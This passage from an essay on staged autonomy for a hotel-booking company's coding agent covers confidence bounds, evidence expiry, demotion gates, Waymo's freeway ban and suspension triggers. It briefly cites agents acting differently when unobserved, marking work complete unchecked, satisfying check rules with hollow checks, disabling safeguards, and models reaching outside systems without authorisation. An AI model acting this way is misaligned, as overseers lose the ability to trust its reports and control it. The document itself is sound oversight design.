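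These layers resemble those in a large company's financial reporting, where managers run the controls, internal auditors test them, an outside auditor gives an opinion, and the board oversees the process. But here the external auditors are due before the control standards. Because assurance always needs criteria, an auditor hired in December could not give it until there was an agreed standard to judge the controls against.

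An auditor whom the company hires and pays would also get at most grade 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. Hiring an auditor doesn't settle the level of assurance either, since the engagement could be three weeks with outside access or several years with full access. If the booking company's vendor advertises in 2027 that outside auditors have checked its model, the decision-maker should ask for the auditor's scope and terms before she gives the model any credit. If the vendor won't share them, she should treat the model as unaudited.

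## Granting autonomy in stages and withdrawing it

The booking company wants to know how its agent behaves when nobody approves its changes, and the best evidence would come from letting it work that way. If the company waits for that evidence before granting any autonomy, it will never get it. But granting the whole step after supervised trials alone would expose all 2,000 hotels to an arrangement that nobody has seen in operation. The company can instead make the first unattended stage small enough that it could tolerate the harm if the decision proved wrong, then use the results to decide about the next stage.

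### Why supervised results may not carry over

Supervised work yields the 2,079 trials in about 11 weeks. The examiner in those trials never helps the agent, but conditions will still change when the review ends. Staff will probably give the agent more and harder work once it no longer has to wait for approvals. Faults can also build on one another, because a change may then start from dozens of earlier changes that nobody has read, whereas each change in the trials starts from code that somebody has checked. An agent that has noticed the review may also behave differently without it.

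People may also be catching more mistakes than anyone records. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied the logs of 45 working sessions between one developer and a coding agent. The agent edited code in 893 episodes, each running from one human request to the next. They estimate that 23% of these episodes ended without any independent check after the agent's last edit (the plausible range is 17% to 36%). The agent also marked 322 to-do items complete after editing, 58% of them without running a check in between. The developer could still catch a mistake in this unchecked work, but an agent that deploys alone would send the mistake to customers. The rates come from a single developer, and they exclude any tests he ran by hand outside the agent.

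### Stages for the booking company

In the plan below, a person still examines every change, but only after it has reached the number of hotels shown.

| Stage | Hotels reached before a person looks | Clean changes needed | Time | Largest loss from one fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 0 | 2,079 | 11 weeks | None |
| Pilot | 100 | 300 | 1.5 weeks | $80,000 |
| Wider pilot | 500 | 700 | 3.5 weeks | $400,000 |
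| All hotels | 2,000 | 1,995 | 10.5 weeks | $1.6 million |

The estimated loss is $800 a hotel, assuming the nightly comparison of reservations catches a fault within a day. The permission caps stay in place at every stage, and no stage includes the shared component.

After 300 unattended changes with no serious fault, the company can be 95% confident that the serious-fault rate is below 1 in 100. A total of 1,000 such changes after the wider pilot lowers that bound to 1 in 334, and a total of 2,995 after the last stage lowers it to the company's limit of 1 in 1,000. The company can add the counts from different stages only if the agent, the safeguards and the mix of work stay the same.

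An agent that did well under supervision might commit serious faults in 1 of every 100 changes without it. If the whole step were granted at once, the agent would commit about 100 serious faults in a year, at a cost of $2 million. Under the staged plan, it has a 95% chance of committing one during the pilot, when a fault can reach only 100 hotels. The pilot is much less likely to expose an agent that is slightly over the limit. An agent that commits serious faults in 1 of every 500 changes has a 55% chance of passing the pilot and a 14% chance of passing both pilots, though it also does less damage in the meantime.

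A serious fault should send the agent back one stage and restart that stage's count of changes. Ending the project would be too harsh, because even an agent whose serious-fault rate is a tenth of the limit has a 26% chance of at least one serious fault in 2,995 changes. But the company must limit the number of attempts, because an agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 changes without a serious fault on one attempt and a 23% chance of doing so at least once in five.

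The pilot hotels should know what they are joining and be free to leave. They should also resemble the other hotels. A manager who wants a smooth pilot will be tempted to pick 100 small hotels with simple bookings, but the results would be a poor guide to how the agent would perform at a resort with four restaurants and a conference centre.

After the last stage, people examine a random tenth of the changes. This costs about $25,000 a year, compared with $250,000 for approving every change, and continues to provide some evidence.

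### When evidence expires

An agent can get worse even when nobody at the company has changed it. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) lists causes including updated models, altered tool interfaces and expired permissions. It describes an agent that legal staff at a large aerospace company built for themselves. When the agent began handling sensitive work, someone asked how anyone would find out if it stopped working correctly, and nobody could answer.

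Different changes make different evidence out of date:

| What changes | Evidence that expires | Evidence that mostly survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's model | The trials and the agent's past record | Tests of permission limits and spending caps |
| The reviewer's model | The planted-fault results and the trials | Estimates of how the agent behaves unguarded |
| Tools or permissions | The permission tests and the worst credible loss | Trials of work that doesn't use the new tools |
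| The setting, such as hotels in a new country | The claim that the trials resemble real work | Planted-fault results for kinds of fault that both settings share |

New models arrive quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the booking company replaces its agent's model every three months, each model makes about 2,500 changes. Even if none of them has a serious fault, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of serious faults is below about 1 in 835. It would therefore never confirm its limit at that confidence before a new model made the evidence out of date. The supervised trials alone would take 11 of each model's 13 weeks.

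One remedy is to keep each model for longer. If a company replaced its model yearly, the supervised trials and the three later stages would take about 27 weeks, leaving 25 for the full step. But the newer model may be safer. A company that stayed with Claude Mythos 5 would have missed the sharp fall in simulated attacks that came with Mythos 5.1. A company could also test faster by having the new model redo past changes on a copy of the software, although people would still have to examine the results.

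### Partial credit for a similar model

The assessor might also give the new model some credit for its predecessor's record. She began with a 40% chance that the agent and its safeguards were over the limit, and the first estimate after 2,079 clean trials was about 7.7%. Let c be the chance that the new model behaves like the old one in the ways that matter. If it doesn't, she is back where she started:

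Chance that the new arrangement is over the limit = c × 7.7% + (1 − c) × 40%

She then needs enough clean trials to bring the audit risk down to 5% again.

| Chance that the new model behaves like the old one | Chance of being over the limit | New trials needed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 11% | 782 | 4 weeks |
| 70% | 17% | 1,246 | 6.5 weeks |
| 50% | 24% | 1,562 | 8 weeks |
| 0% | 40% | 2,079 | 11 weeks |

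Partial credit saves a lot of time only if she is confident that the two models are alike, and 90% confidence is hard to justify when recent versions have differed so much.

Capability tests are becoming less useful for measuring the difference. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Cotra's account of Opus 4.6 illustrates the problem. METR rates a model by how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model completes about half the time. It put Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 at about 12, but the second estimate had a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. On this measure, the new model might have been anywhere from barely better than the old one to 13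 times better.

METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still weaker at work that needs judgment than at work a computer can check. When models designed new evaluations, for example, METR's staff found none useful. A decision-maker can't assume that improvement in one kind of task carries over to the other. METR (2026) therefore limited the main comparison in its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 to verifiable tasks, on which it judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1.

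The overall trend is more reliable than any one model's score. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the rate of improvement changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift individual models' scores by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend helps forecast how soon the booking company's evidence will be out of date. For partial credit, the assessor has to compare two particular models, and their scores don't measure how often either model commits serious faults.

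She would learn more by running both models on the same few hundred past changes. As with announced and unannounced trials, she can compare how often each model does more common things, such as editing a failing test, asking for help or trying to reach a forbidden system. If the two differ clearly on any of these, she should not count the old model's trials as evidence for the new one.

### Gates and automatic demotion

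Khan and Kumar K S propose making an agent's autonomy depend on continuing evidence. Their scale runs from L0, where the agent only suggests code, to L4, where it merges and deploys within a policy that people have set. The booking company's step is at L4. To reach that level, an agent would need four things:

- a signed record of where each piece of its work came from
- a good completion rate on tasks with hidden tests that decide whether the work is right
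- a log that allows an assessor to replay what happened
- a mechanism that revokes the permission automatically if results get worse

The agent would lose its level of autonomy if a measure crossed its threshold in a repeated test or in live use, as might happen after a model upgrade.

Nobody has tested these gates. The researchers built a recording system and ran it on the 45 sessions, where it produced consistent replays and detected a deliberate alteration of the log. They haven't built the set of tasks with hidden tests or the part that would enforce the levels. The system records whether a check ran, but not whether the work passed it.

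Their results also show a weakness in gates generally. The first version of their software classed 42% of the code-editing episodes as unverified. After they changed it to recognise more kinds of check, the figure for the same episodes fell to 25%. With a 30% threshold, an agent would have failed under the first version and passed under the last for identical work. A company therefore has to hold the measuring method constant along with the threshold. It should also expect an agent to satisfy a rule such as "run a check after every edit" with checks that prove very little.

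Levy and Berger make a more modest proposal, in which each agent gets a "readiness contract", a list of observable conditions such as working tools, correctly formatted output and a named owner. The checks run on a schedule and again after a change of model, tool, data source or permission, and a failed check can restrict the agent's use until somebody fixes the cause. Their prototype reached the expected decision in all six test scenarios, but they wrote the scenarios themselves and haven't measured how many real failures it would miss. The prototype is itself an AI model, so the same kinds of change could degrade it too. An agent that passes the checks is in working order, but its fault rate could still be too high.

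Automatic demotion also depends on detecting faults in time. If the booking agent's serious-fault rate jumped to 1 in 100, it would commit about two serious faults a week. People examine a tenth of the changes, so on average they would not find a serious fault until the tenth one, after about five weeks and $200,000 in losses, which is the whole year's budget.

Tracking a more common event gives an earlier warning. Suppose the automated reviewer normally blocks 3% of changes, or about 6 a week, and the company sets an alarm to go off at 12 in a week. False alarms would occur about once every 15 months. If the blocking rate doubled, the alarm would go off after about two weeks on average. The alarm would miss a new kind of fault that the reviewer can't detect, so the random examinations are still necessary.

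### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo has far more evidence of how its cars perform unattended than any company is likely to have for a software agent. In Waymo's analysis of 271 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Yet on 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety".

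Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway rides in May after its cars drove into construction zones. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, and it resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries.

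The DMV's order and Waymo's crash figures can both be right. Waymo had opened freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so most of the 271 million miles probably came from ordinary streets. Even a crash rate calculated for freeways alone would not capture this failure, because a car that drives among road workers without hitting anyone adds no crashes to the count. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) makes a similar point about passengers, whose ride can go badly wrong without a collision.

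Averages can hide differences between cities too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Compared with local drivers, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

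The booking company could make the same mistake. If 95% of its agent's changes have a serious-fault rate of 1 in 2,000, and the other 5%, for hotels in a new country, have a rate of 1 in 100, the average is

0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000975

This is just within the limit of 1 in 1,000, although the agent is ten times over it in the new country. The company should grant autonomy separately for each setting and start each new setting at the supervised stage.

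California's response is a fairly good model for withdrawing autonomy. The DMV removed the permission that had caused trouble and let the cars keep driving on city streets. Waymo went further and paused freeway rides in all five areas, which makes sense if the cars share the weakness everywhere. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, in effect returning to the supervised stage.

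The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. That is a better condition than a fixed waiting period, especially because the corrective measures after May hadn't stopped the incursions. But the ban may reduce safety, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. Whether injuries increase depends on how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers on freeways, which an average over all roads doesn't show.

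### Triggers, and who may pull them

A company should decide what would end an agent's autonomy before an incident happens, because afterwards somebody will have a strong reason to explain the incident away. After its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had already described both tendencies in the reports it publishes with its models. A known warning sign is more useful if somebody has already written down what must happen when it appears.

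For the booking company, once the agent has the full step, the list might be:

| Trigger | Consequence | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent disables a safeguard, exposes personal data or reaches a system outside the written step | It loses all unattended permissions at once | An automatic check, or any engineer on duty |
| Three other serious faults in a calendar month | It returns to the supervised stage | The assessor |
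| The reviewer blocks 12 or more changes in a week | A person approves every change until somebody explains the rise | An automatic check |
| The nightly comparison or the logging doesn't run | It deploys nothing until they run again | An automatic check |
| The model, tools or setting change | It returns to the stage that the surviving evidence supports | An automatic check, confirmed by the assessor |
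| The developer reports a serious incident with the same model | The assessor decides within two working days whether to suspend it | The assessor |

An agent exactly at the limit would commit three serious faults in a month about once every 19 months. An agent at ten times the limit would do so almost every month, although the company could count only the faults it found.

Suspending the agent's autonomy should be much easier than restoring it. A week of suspension costs about $4,800 in human approvals, while an agent with a serious-fault rate of 1 in 100 does about $38,000 of damage in a week. If the reviewers would catch those faults, suspension is worthwhile when there is more than about a 1 in 8 chance that the agent has become that bad. An engineer who suspects a problem should be able to suspend the agent without proof or her manager's agreement, and nobody should penalise her for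 a false alarm made in good faith.

The decision-maker should restore the permission only with the assessor's written opinion that somebody has found the cause and tested the fix against it. The project manager shouldn't be able to restore it, because he gains from having the agent back. The agent must have no access to the triggers.

Developers can also choose to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But a company may choose not to pause, and Waymo's cars were still on California's freeways when the DMV acted. Where an agent can harm outsiders, someone outside the company should also be able to stop it. The booking company could give each hotel a contractual right to have a person approve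 any change before it reaches that hotel.

None of this works if the company can no longer do without the agent's autonomy. If the reviewers have all moved to other jobs, suspending that autonomy will also stop urgent repairs, so managers will hesitate to do it. The company should keep enough trained reviewers to take over, and should practise the switch a couple of times a year. It also needs reviewers to recheck the changes already in service, since a suspension leaves those in place. Rechecking each week of the agent's past work takes about 32 hours.
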